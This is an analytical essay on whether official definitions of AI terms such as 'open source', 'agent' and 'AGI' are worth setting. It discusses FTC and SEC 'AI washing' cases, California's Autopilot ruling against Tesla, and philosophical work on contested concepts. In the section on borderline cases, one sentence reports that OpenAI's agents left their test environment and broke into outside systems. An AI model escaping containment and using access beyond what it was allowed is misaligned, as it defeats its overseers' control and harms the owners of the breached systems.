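A definition lasts longest when someone with no stake in the answer can easily check whether something meets it. Astronomers can do this for Pluto, and an inspector can do much of it for a farm. Nobody could do it for AGI, and appointing experts did not help much because they would have had to invent the test. Precision alone is not enough. The compute threshold is more exact than the definition of "planet" but harder to check, because the developer holds the evidence.

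Penalties matter when sellers profit from a label, as the food cases show, but they have to be both large and likely to be imposed. Constant had been selling for seven years before he was sentenced to prison. Inspecting more shipments probably deters fraud better than longer sentences do, because someone who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to care how long the sentence is.

Numbers in official definitions need a stated purpose and a review date. The FCC acknowledged in 1999 that 200 kbps would become too slow, but it kept the figure until 2010. Annual reports did not force a revision, because each one could repeat the old number. A better rule would require the agency to change the figure every few years or publish its reasons for keeping it. That rule would not have prevented the 2026 argument, which was about how to use the figure.

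Definitions also last longer when less depends on a single yes-or-no decision. Under the early terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to new technology, so both companies had a strong reason to dispute what the term meant. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the supplier of a model that crosses the compute threshold takes on extra duties but can contest the classification. US organic rules let a product with at least 70 percent organic ingredients say that it is "made with" them, so a producer who just misses the main label can still make an accurate claim.

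None of these conditions ensures that the public learns the official meaning. Shoppers credit organic food with health benefits that the rules do not guarantee, and households call slow connections broadband. The clearest success is "eight planets", which schools taught to children each year. Mainly lawyers and compliance staff learn the official meanings of "AI system" and "systemic risk", and they can apply them correctly while everyone else keeps using the words differently.

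## Policing misleading claims without defining the words

When American regulators enforce consumer law, they start from the meaning buyers already give a claim, so the public doesn't have to learn an official one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can sue a company over what it promises about its "AI agents" even though no federal law defines the term.

### What a reasonable consumer takes a claim to mean

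The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (1983) explained in a letter to Congress that an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading claim is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertisement actually fooled a customer. It also doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so it avoids the difficulty LaCroix and colleagues had over whether strategic polysemy requires intention.

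Officials judge an advertisement as a whole, from the viewpoint of its target audience. If a claim is only implied, they may need evidence, such as a survey, to show how people understood it. A programmer and a hospital manager could read "open source" differently, and the FTC would ask what a reasonable member of each group would conclude from an advertisement aimed at that group.

A seller is liable if a significant minority of reasonable consumers understand a claim in a false sense, even if it is true in another. The judges in the thermos case, by contrast, asked what the word mainly meant to the public. Under the rule for misleading claims, a vendor whose customers reasonably took "learn" in its everyday sense could not avoid liability by saying it had meant the word technically, which is the defense that strategic polysemy depends on. Small print may not help either, because many people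 read only the headline.

The FTC doesn't hold sellers responsible for every misunderstanding. It quotes a 1963 decision under which a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. It also generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. But it rejected that defence from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertisement encouraged people to believe the antenna was better than others.

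### The rule for investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, polices what companies tell investors. Its Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, as well as omissions of material fact that make other statements misleading. The Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under this rule the SEC must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, though carelessness is enough for some other charges.

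The SEC has no official definition of AI. In December 2025 one of its advisory committees proposed that companies explain in their filings what they mean by the term. Investors could then check each company's claims against the definition it chose. The proposal is not a Commission rule (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026).

### Air AI and other cases

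Lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", after "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case* counts the FTC's August 2025 action against Air AI as the agency's third such case under the Trump administration.

Air AI, based in Arizona, sold software for making sales calls. It advertised that AI agents would replace sales staff, hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes that sounded human, and "do the entire job of a full time agent" with no training or management. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the software often could not place calls to businesses, book appointments or take down email addresses, and that customers had to write an answer in advance for every likely question. According to the complaint, one customer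 spent months building a test agent to answer questions about a building company's floor plans. The agent read out parts of the script that callers were not supposed to hear, hung up on people and invented answers. The complaint also alleges that some buyers never received the software.

The FTC didn't need to decide whether Air AI's software was an agent. The software may have met Willison's definition by running a model in a loop with tools, and still have failed to do what the company promised. But the case is an imperfect test of how the law treats the word, because many of the charges concerned promises about earnings and refunds, made to people who paid up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the software. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that had suggested the FTC might pursue agents or productivity claims, treats the case as an example of AI washing. Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues (2026),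 in *AI Washing*, describe it mainly as a case about earnings.

The case ended in a settlement, which AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* dates to 24 March 2026. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the company and its owners could not pay. They must pay $50,000, about 0.26% of the $19 million that the FTC says customers lost, and may no longer sell business opportunities.

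The FTC also acted against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". That slogan alone might pass as puffery, but the FTC said DoNotPay also promised that customers could "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time". The agency alleged that the service could not replace a lawyer's expertise. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

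The SEC also compares specific claims with the facts. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI. Delphia had claimed to feed its clients' data into a system that picked investments, but it had not built that ability. In 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company. Presto had claimed that its voice product removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but people had to help with most of them. The SEC also sued Alberto Saniger, the former chief executive of the shopping start-up Nate. He told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, but the SEC alleged that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering the orders by hand, as Fernandes and colleagues report.

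The newest cases are cruder. Hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). In one case, the SEC accused two shell companies of impersonating real financial advisers and taking $12.5 million from over 300 people, according to Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026). The AI trading signals they offered did not exist, which can be established without defining AI.

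Claims by established companies will be harder to judge. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement is looking for two types of fraud: schemes that use AI to fool people on social media, and companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

### Whether claims about agents are easier to test

*Agent Washing* (2026), from another law firm, Debevoise, argues that claims about agents expose companies to more legal risk than general claims about AI. A statement that a model "assists with analysis" is hard to disprove. But if a company says its agent "handles onboarding" or "executes trades", a regulator can count how many customers the agent signed up without help and how often it failed. If the company then links the agent to its revenue, any later admission that the agent performed poorly becomes evidence against the earlier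 claim.

The argument is sound, but these claims are testable because of the verb. Debevoise itself calls the noun, "agent", "unusually elastic". A seller who understood this could drop the verb and say only "Powered by AI agents", which would still impress customers and be nearly impossible to disprove.

Debevoise advises companies to agree on their own definitions before they use the words in public, distinguishing at least between automation, assistants that generate text, copilots that use tools, and agents that can plan or act. They should also disclose an agent's weaknesses, because investors can sue over omitted risks as well as invented abilities. If many companies took this advice, each would have something like an official definition written by its lawyers, though the definitions might differ from one company to another.

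In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) is less optimistic about testing because outsiders struggle to verify technical claims. Both views can be right. A customer who uses an agent every day soon learns whether it can book an appointment, but Nate's investors could not see who was entering the orders. An agency that can demand internal records can check such claims much more easily than either.

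### Driving automation and the name "Autopilot"

Car makers faced a similar problem with words before AI agents existed, though engineers had already defined the terms precisely. In 2014 SAE International, a professional body for engineers, published a scale of driving automation, which it has since revised several times.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
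| 0 | Warns, or intervenes briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and correct the system |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing, in those conditions |
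| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The SAE levels describe who is responsible for driving, not how well the car drives. A car that went a thousand miles without a mistake would still be at Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who watches the road. SAE lets manufacturers assign the level and advises against the words "self-driving" and "autonomous" because people use them inconsistently.

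Tesla began using the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" in 2016. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles classed both systems as Level 2. Tesla's website could therefore sell a car as "Full Self-Driving" when an engineering document would describe it as Level 2.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, tested the effect of such names in 2019. It asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of Level 2 systems from several manufacturers, without saying which company made each system. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for every other name, such as "Driving Assistant Plus" and "Super Cruise". Some of the gap may reflect publicity about Tesla, since respondents could have recognised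 the name.

A name is probably not the only influence, though. In a 2022 survey by the same institute of about 600 regular users of these systems, 53 percent of Super Cruise users and 42 percent of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12 percent of those who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, which may have influenced them more than its name did.

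### California's case against Tesla

California's rules let the DMV punish a manufacturer that advertises a car as autonomous when it isn't. The state defines autonomous vehicles as those at SAE Levels 3 to 5, so the DMV didn't have to define Tesla's term "Autopilot". It had to decide whether the name and the text around it suggested that the car met the state's definition. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing said that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

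An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. On 16 December the California DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). In the ruling, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026), the judge found that Tesla followed an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", which is close to a legal finding of strategic polysemy.

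The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV instead gave the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". Tesla complied, and the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that there would be no suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It also stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which Electrek notes led drivers towards the $99-a-month system that still has "self-driving" in its name.

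Tesla is also trying to overturn the ruling and calls the finding baseless, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. According to MotorBiscuit, the company argues that nobody can buy one of its cars without seeing "clear and repeated statements" about the technology's limits. That argument is reasonable if buyers read those statements before they choose the car. But in the FTC's view, a seller who attracts a customer with a false claim may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying.

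Regulators in Europe got a bigger change without a finding of false advertising. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that in October Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while seeking approval there. The American site kept the old name. The European version is more restricted, but the timing suggests that Tesla changed the name because the old one had become a disadvantage. Regulators have a strong position when a company can't sell a product without their approval.

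### What deception law misses

Fernandes and colleagues, a working group of the International Trademark Association, compared the rules in several regions, including Brazil, China, Europe and the United States. They concluded that existing laws on deception and unfair competition are generally adequate for dealing with AI washing, and they found no gaps that needed new legislation. They also found no major court decisions on AI washing, so the laws are largely untested against it.

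Enforcement is slow. In a May 2018 letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2018), a consumer group, and its ally Consumer Watchdog asked California to act against the name "Autopilot". The state's decision came more than seven years later, when Tesla had been using the name for eleven years. Tesla even used the delay as a defence, arguing that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" since they first appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). AI products change much faster than cars, so a ruling on a chatbot that took seven years would come years after people had stopped using it.

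Private lawsuits don't fill the gap. A driver who paid a few thousand dollars for software has little reason to sue Tesla alone, so lawyers try to combine many buyers in a class action. In 2025 a federal judge allowed a class action by California customers who said Tesla had falsely claimed on its website that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 an appeals court reversed that decision because the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) describes the ruling, which does not decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked a larger panel of the court to reconsider. An agency like the FTC has an advantage because it only has to show that a claim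 was likely to mislead.

Vague claims are harder to police than false ones. Elsayed lists "intelligent" and "smart", used with no technical detail, as a type of AI washing, but a court may well treat them as puffery. "Reasoning" is hard to police because a company can point to its model's intermediate text, and the FTC would need a survey to show that buyers take the name to promise more, such as steps that follow rules. California could compare "Autopilot" with an official category that engineers had already defined. No such category exists for reasoning or agents, so a regulator has to challenge a more specific claim.

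A free model release is not automatically exempt from the FTC Act, because a claim can be material if it affects what people do with a product. The Act covers practices "in or affecting commerce", though, and in a statement on advertising the FTC (2016) limited its enforcement policy to commercial speech. Rules that protect investors apply to such a release only if the claim also affects the purchase or sale of securities.

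A software case suggests how this might work for "open source". In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the promoters of a free database program who advertised it as "free and open source". They had copied the program from a company called Neo4j and wrongly removed a licence term that restricted commercial use. Neo4j sued them as a competitor, under a different law from the one the FTC enforces. The promoters gave the program away but sold related services, and their claim drew customers from Neo4j's paid version. The court didn't need the Open Source Initiative's definition, because it could compare the advertising with the licence.

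A company that releases a restricted model as "open source" and earns money from hosting it could face a similar suit from a competitor. The law would be much less likely to apply to a university laboratory that sells nothing, or a hobbyist who puts the wrong tag on a model on Hugging Face, even though other people may build products on their models.

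## The arguments for and against fixing meanings

Regulators can punish false claims about AI without defining the disputed words, so an official definition has to add something. The case that it does has five premises:

1. Buyers and lawmakers need words that they and sellers understand in the same way.
2. Ordinary usage won't supply such words while sellers profit from ambiguity.
3. Some body, such as a legislature or a standards organisation, can set a meaning.
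4. That meaning will reach the public.
5. The benefits will exceed the costs of gaming and staleness.

If all five premises are true, some organization should issue official definitions of terms like "open source AI" and "agent". But if each premise is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

### The need for shared words

The best evidence for this need comes from legislation, because lawmakers who write an exemption have to specify who gets it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reported a 2025 talk in which its EU policy analyst, Jordan Maris, said that the European Union, Canada, the United States and China were all drafting AI laws, often with special provisions for open source. In the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, well-meant attempts to allow for open source made the text more complex because nobody had drawn clear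 boundaries.

Amanda Brock of OpenUK argued in The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024) that it was no mistake to leave "cloud" and "mobile" undefined, because they are categories of products and services rather than a distinct thing. But "cloud" is a poor example, because NIST, the US standards agency, defined cloud computing in 2011 so that buyers could compare offers. Its definition lists five characteristics, including on-demand service and metered use.

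A better objection is that a law needs a defined term but not a popular one. The AI Act could have called its category "exempt licences", and nobody would have fought over an admired name. Lawmakers prefer familiar words because most readers will guess roughly what they mean, but those words cause disputes when companies want them for advertising. The need for a shared meaning therefore doesn't by itself show that "open source" should be the term given that meaning.

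### Whether usage will supply them

For years, campaigners accused Meta, OpenAI and others of misusing "open", but the companies carried on. Mitchell concluded that critics have little leverage when new technology and new money are at stake. But money isn't the only cause of confusion, so removing the commercial pressure would not guarantee agreement. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* quotes a 1999 textbook that found "no universally accepted definition" of "agent", long before anyone sold language models.

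Usage has also settled meanings in some cases. Willison observed that programmers came to define "agent" as "tools in a loop" without any authority deciding it. Programmers lose time when they misunderstand each other, so they have a reason to agree on a meaning, whereas a vendor may make a sale because a customer misunderstands "agent". The premise that usage alone won't settle meanings is convincing when one side gains from the other's mistake.

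Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, ask whether bad concepts might drive out good ones, as bad money does under Gresham's law because people spend debased coins and keep the sound ones. A seller who uses "agent" in a demanding sense gets no credit for it if buyers have learned to expect a chatbot, so the seller has less reason to be careful. They raise this only as a possibility, and the spread of "open weight" is a counterexample.

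### Whether there is a correct meaning to set

Perens told FOSS Force (2025) that most AI vendors have not accepted OSI as an authority. A legislature can set a meaning for legal purposes without the vendors' acceptance, though a philosopher might still doubt that there is a right meaning to find.

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people can reasonably dispute the proper use of words like "art" and "democracy" forever. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are the team that plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for accuracy, and each team's supporters call their own team the champions. They are arguing about the same thing, because every team learned the game from one admired team of the past, but no general rule can decide which of them has best carried on that team's way of playing.

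The first five of Gallie's seven conditions describe a contested concept, and the last two distinguish it from a word that merely confuses two different ideas. The table shows roughly how they apply to the AI terms.

| Condition | "Open source" | "Agent" | "Reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word praises an achievement | Yes | Mainly in advertising | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | Licence, weights, code, data | Autonomy, tools, memory | Right answers, valid steps |
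| People can rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New circumstances can change what counts | Yes, as trained models did | Yes | Yes |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently | Yes | Mostly specialists | Mostly specialists |
| All sides accept the same original example | Yes, free software | No | Partly, since some start from people and others from logic |
| Rivalry plausibly improves the thing itself | Arguably | Little sign of it | Arguably, because critics design tests |

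"Agent" looks confused rather than contested. People who use the word with thermostats in mind and people who use it with employees in mind never shared an original example, so they can split it into two terms, as Chalmers recommends, without losing anything. Splitting "open source" doesn't end the dispute, because each side wants the unqualified term for its own version. *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* describes disputes like this, in which speakers use a word in conflicting ways to argue about how people should use it. Meta and OSI were partly doing this when Meta called Llama open source and OSI denied it.

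Gallie thought such arguments could be worthwhile, because good evidence can rationally win over a waverer even if it leaves committed opponents unmoved. Someone unsure whether open source AI requires published data might reasonably change sides after reading how researchers used Olmo's full dataset to study how the model memorises and forgets. Gallie also hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would value their rivals' criticism. But his defence of endless rivalry depends on how much harm it does, and he accepted that the harm could be too great. In AI, some of the harm falls on buyers who took no part in the argument.

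Gallie's argument gives OSI and the European Commission reason to be modest about their definitions, but not to stop writing them. A football league awards its title on points without claiming to have proved which team plays the most beautiful football. An official body can likewise choose a workable meaning for a term, as long as it admits that the meaning is a choice.

### Clear cases and borderline cases

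Even a well-chosen definition won't decide every case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly bans cars, but it may or may not ban bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people couldn't use it to make rules. The core is surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and new inventions keep adding to it. Logic can't settle these cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them, partly by considering what the law ought to be.

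Apertus 1.5 is close to a clear case for the AI Act's exemption, since its makers released nearly everything under a standard licence. A model with a licence like BLOOM's, which bans certain harmful uses, is a borderline case. The Commission, and ultimately the Court of Justice, will decide such cases. OSI publishes a definition but doesn't certify systems, so nobody can rule on whether a particular data description is detailed enough to meet it.

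Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and fidelity to law*, replied that people interpret a whole provision by its aims, not single words by their standard instances. His counterexample, which Schauer (2008) discusses in *Vehicles in the Park*, was a truck in perfect working order that someone wants to put in a park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether a rule against vehicles in the park covered it without asking what the rule was for.

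Officials can reasonably read a definition by its purpose when they know what a product can do, but with AI a literal reading will sometimes be safer. For example, a coding agent in a sealed test environment appears to fit California's July 2026 text for agentic AI, since it pursues goals and runs code. An official who considered the law's purpose might exempt the agent because a sealed system can't hurt anyone. But that same month, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into outside systems.

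### Getting people to adopt a meaning

Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering", and they disagree over whether anyone can make an improved meaning catch on. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen is pessimistic for three reasons. A word's meaning depends partly on how people introduced it and passed it on, and nobody can change that history. It also depends on billions of uses over long periods, which no organisation controls. Even someone who knew all those facts would not know how they combine to produce a meaning.

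Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, adds that announcing one's own meaning for a word is easy but achieves little, because the word's meaning in the language stays the same. Mozilla made such an announcement about "open" in its small print.

Thomasson is more optimistic and treats words as cultural artefacts, which people can change on purpose. Henne recommends projects that start from a practical problem and work from the bottom up. The definition of an agent as "tools in a loop" had both advantages, at least among programmers. OSI's definition addressed a problem for lawmakers, but large companies did not accept OSI's authority.

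Queloz and Bieber think the pessimists overlook institutions. The World Health Organization regularly revises its classification of diseases, and doctors, insurers and regulators adopt the changes because their training and paperwork depend on it. Lawyers learn new legal meanings in much the same way. Societies can decide how much of this kind of control to create.

The comparison cases fit this view. Schools taught "eight planets" because teachers use textbooks and set examinations, while no institution taught households the official speed for broadband. Cappelen could reply that the astronomers didn't control the result and were lucky that teachers cared. That may be so, but a regulator needs to know which institutions will pass a meaning on, not to control English. "Agent" and "reasoning" have no obvious equivalent of the school textbook.

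Official definitions can help even if the public doesn't know them. Most shoppers could not recite the organic rules, but the organic food they buy still comes from inspected farms. It is enough that sellers follow the definition and buyers know roughly what the label is for. This does little for OSI's case, because OSI cannot make sellers follow its definitions.

Queloz and Bieber also question whether easy control over concepts is desirable. A government with that power might abuse it. It could even shape what citizens mean by "legitimate", and their consent would then be a product of its power instead of a check on it. Queloz and Bieber would accept control in particular fields if the body exercising it works in a limited domain, declares what it is doing and answers to someone who can remove it. A rule about what companies may print on a product easily meets the first condition. OSI has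 more trouble with the last, because its bylaws, as Kühn points out, let the sitting board reject the results of board elections.

### When a weak definition is worse than none

Kühn used to assure people that anything OSI called open source gave them all the rights they deserved. He stopped when OSI issued its AI definition, whose data requirements he thinks are too weak. Schneier went further and wrote that OSI seemed to have been "co-opted" by companies that want both secrecy and the open source label. Both worry that an official body can make a weakened definition respectable.

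Whether this happens depends on how buyers react. Suppose every buyer needs something the label suggests, such as the training data. If *s* is the share of labelled products that lack it and *c* is the share of buyers who check for themselves, the share of buyers misled is (1 − *c*) × *s*.

| Situation | Products lacking it (*s*) | Buyers who check (*c*) | Buyers misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No official definition | 80% | 50% | 40% |
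| Weak definition, buyers stay careful | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Weak definition, buyers relax | 60% | 20% | 48% |

In this example, the weak definition does harm only if fewer than a third of buyers keep checking. Nobody has measured how an official label affects whether people choosing AI models keep checking, but shoppers' misplaced trust in "natural" food labels suggests that some may stop.

A weak definition can also protect sellers, as the organic rules protected egg producers with roofed porches. A company whose model met an official definition of "open source" could cite that definition against customers who had expected more.

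OSI's definition is less dangerous than Kühn feared. Hardly any leading model meets it, so it has given little respectability to restricted ones. Kühn's worry applies more to the Commission's reading of "free and open-source licence", which requires much less than OSI's definition but comes with legal benefits and the authority of a government. A supplier that qualified could truthfully advertise the fact, and many buyers would probably take it to mean more than it does.

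Kühn's alternative was to call the text "recommendations", which would have let lawmakers use the analysis without committing OSI to a verdict. Companies can easily ignore recommendations, but they have mostly ignored the definition as well.

### Leaving the words to usage

Mitchell doubts that "open source AI", which he regards as a vague marketing term, needs a central referee. He expects the phrase to remain malleable and profitable, and expects English to survive it, as it survived "cloud-based". Defenders of this position can add that courts already punish specific lies, that contracts can spell out what matters, and that Queloz and Bieber make a liberal case for letting concepts compete. Leaving the term without an official definition also requires almost nothing, and there is no definition to go out of date.

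Deception law has a serious gap, however, because it protects what reasonable buyers understand. If sellers misuse a word until buyers expect nothing from it, the word no longer deceives anyone and the misuse becomes legal. Buyers still lose something, because an honest seller then has no short way to tell them that its product is different.

### Replacing the word with a list

Brock's preference for defining only the components of AI is one version of this approach. For agents, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* proposes "agenticness", which is a matter of degree and covers interaction with an environment, goal-directed behaviour, learning, coherence over time and autonomy. The CSIS questions about what a system can start by itself are another example.

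This approach removes the incentive to fight over a label. A vendor might have to write that its product edits code, works for up to six hours, keeps notes between sessions and needs a person's approval before it installs anything. A buyer can test each of those statements.

But the items on a list need definitions too. Companies already disagree about "autonomy", and Brock herself would accept an "Open Model Definition" to fill the gap between software and data, which would itself be an official definition. Lists also take time to read. American food packages carry a detailed nutrition table, yet sellers still print "natural" on the front because it attracts buyers. A legal exemption either applies or doesn't, so a list can inform that decision but can't replace it.

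### A separate definition for each purpose

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies conceptual engineering to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It considers what the concept needs to serve its purpose, rather than what AGI "really" means, then scores published definitions on five criteria and checks how each would be governed. On this approach, a safety regulator could define AGI by whether a system can act dangerously without supervision, and an economist by whether it can replace paid work, without either being wrong.

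This fits Hart's account, since officials need to know a rule's purpose to decide borderline cases sensibly. It also makes a definition easier to revise. The FCC could have raised its broadband speed by asking only whether the old figure still measured adequate service, not whether it was the "true" meaning of the word. The scoring method is limited because it leaves out definitions that trigger contractual rights, such as the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, and considers them only as questions of governance, though people have the most reason to manipulate them.

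The main drawback of official definitions is that one word acquires several of them. A company could pass the Commission's test for "open source", fail OSI's, and use the term in advertisements without saying which test it had passed. *Rigor in AI* (2025) suggests a partial answer. It asks researchers to narrow a contested idea into an explicit definition, and also to avoid terms whose other meanings could mislead readers. A regulator could follow this advice by giving its category a plain name of its own, or by requiring advertisers who rely on the legal sense to name the law.

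### Remedies in the design

Many of these objections concern how official bodies write and maintain definitions, so better design could answer some of them.

The FCC's slowness in updating its definition of broadband suggests that a review has to force a decision. A definition could lapse on a fixed date unless the body responsible for it renewed it and gave reasons. Each renewal could invite lobbying, though. Successive US administrations issued, withdrew and brought back a rule on outdoor access for organic hens. When a definition includes a numerical threshold, a revised threshold can apply only to new products. If the European Commission lowered its computing threshold for models trained after a certain date, it would cover efficient new models without also covering weaker old ones.

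**Version numbers.** Kühn's worry that OSI can't tighten its rules later would matter less if projects claimed to meet "version 1.0" instead of claiming to be open source AI in general. A stricter version 2.0 would then not make their earlier statements false. However, old versions can stay in use. The Linux kernel still uses the 1991 version of the GNU General Public License, although a newer one appeared in 2007. That does no harm in a licence, but a weak old definition could remain attractive because it is easier to meet. An end date for new claims under each version would prevent this. The scheme would also depend on sellers printing the version number, and advertisements tend to omit such details.

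The Open Source Initiative's 2024 report on its drafting process described verifying whether systems conform as the organisation's "next exercise". Reading a licence is quick, but retraining a model to check the developer's description of its training data is expensive. It would cost less for an auditor to use that description to rebuild one percent of the dataset, then compare it confidentially with the same part of the original. That would catch vague or false descriptions, though not every fault in the data. For agents, a tester could run the product on a buyer's own tasks and count how often a person had to step in. Testers also need to be independent, which is harder if they take fees from the companies they test, as organic certifiers do from the farms they inspect.

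**Penalties.** As the labelling model showed, a fine achieves little until somebody can test for violations. OSI can't impose fines because, as Kühn notes, it never secured a trademark on "open source". Governments can, but heavy fines give companies a reason to fight over every borderline case or to stop using the word. Dropping the word is good when a product never deserved it, but harmful when a small laboratory with a well-documented model does so because it can't afford a lawyer. Scaling fines to the revenue the label brought in, and letting developers correct a first mistake without punishment, would put most of the pressure on sellers who profit from the word.
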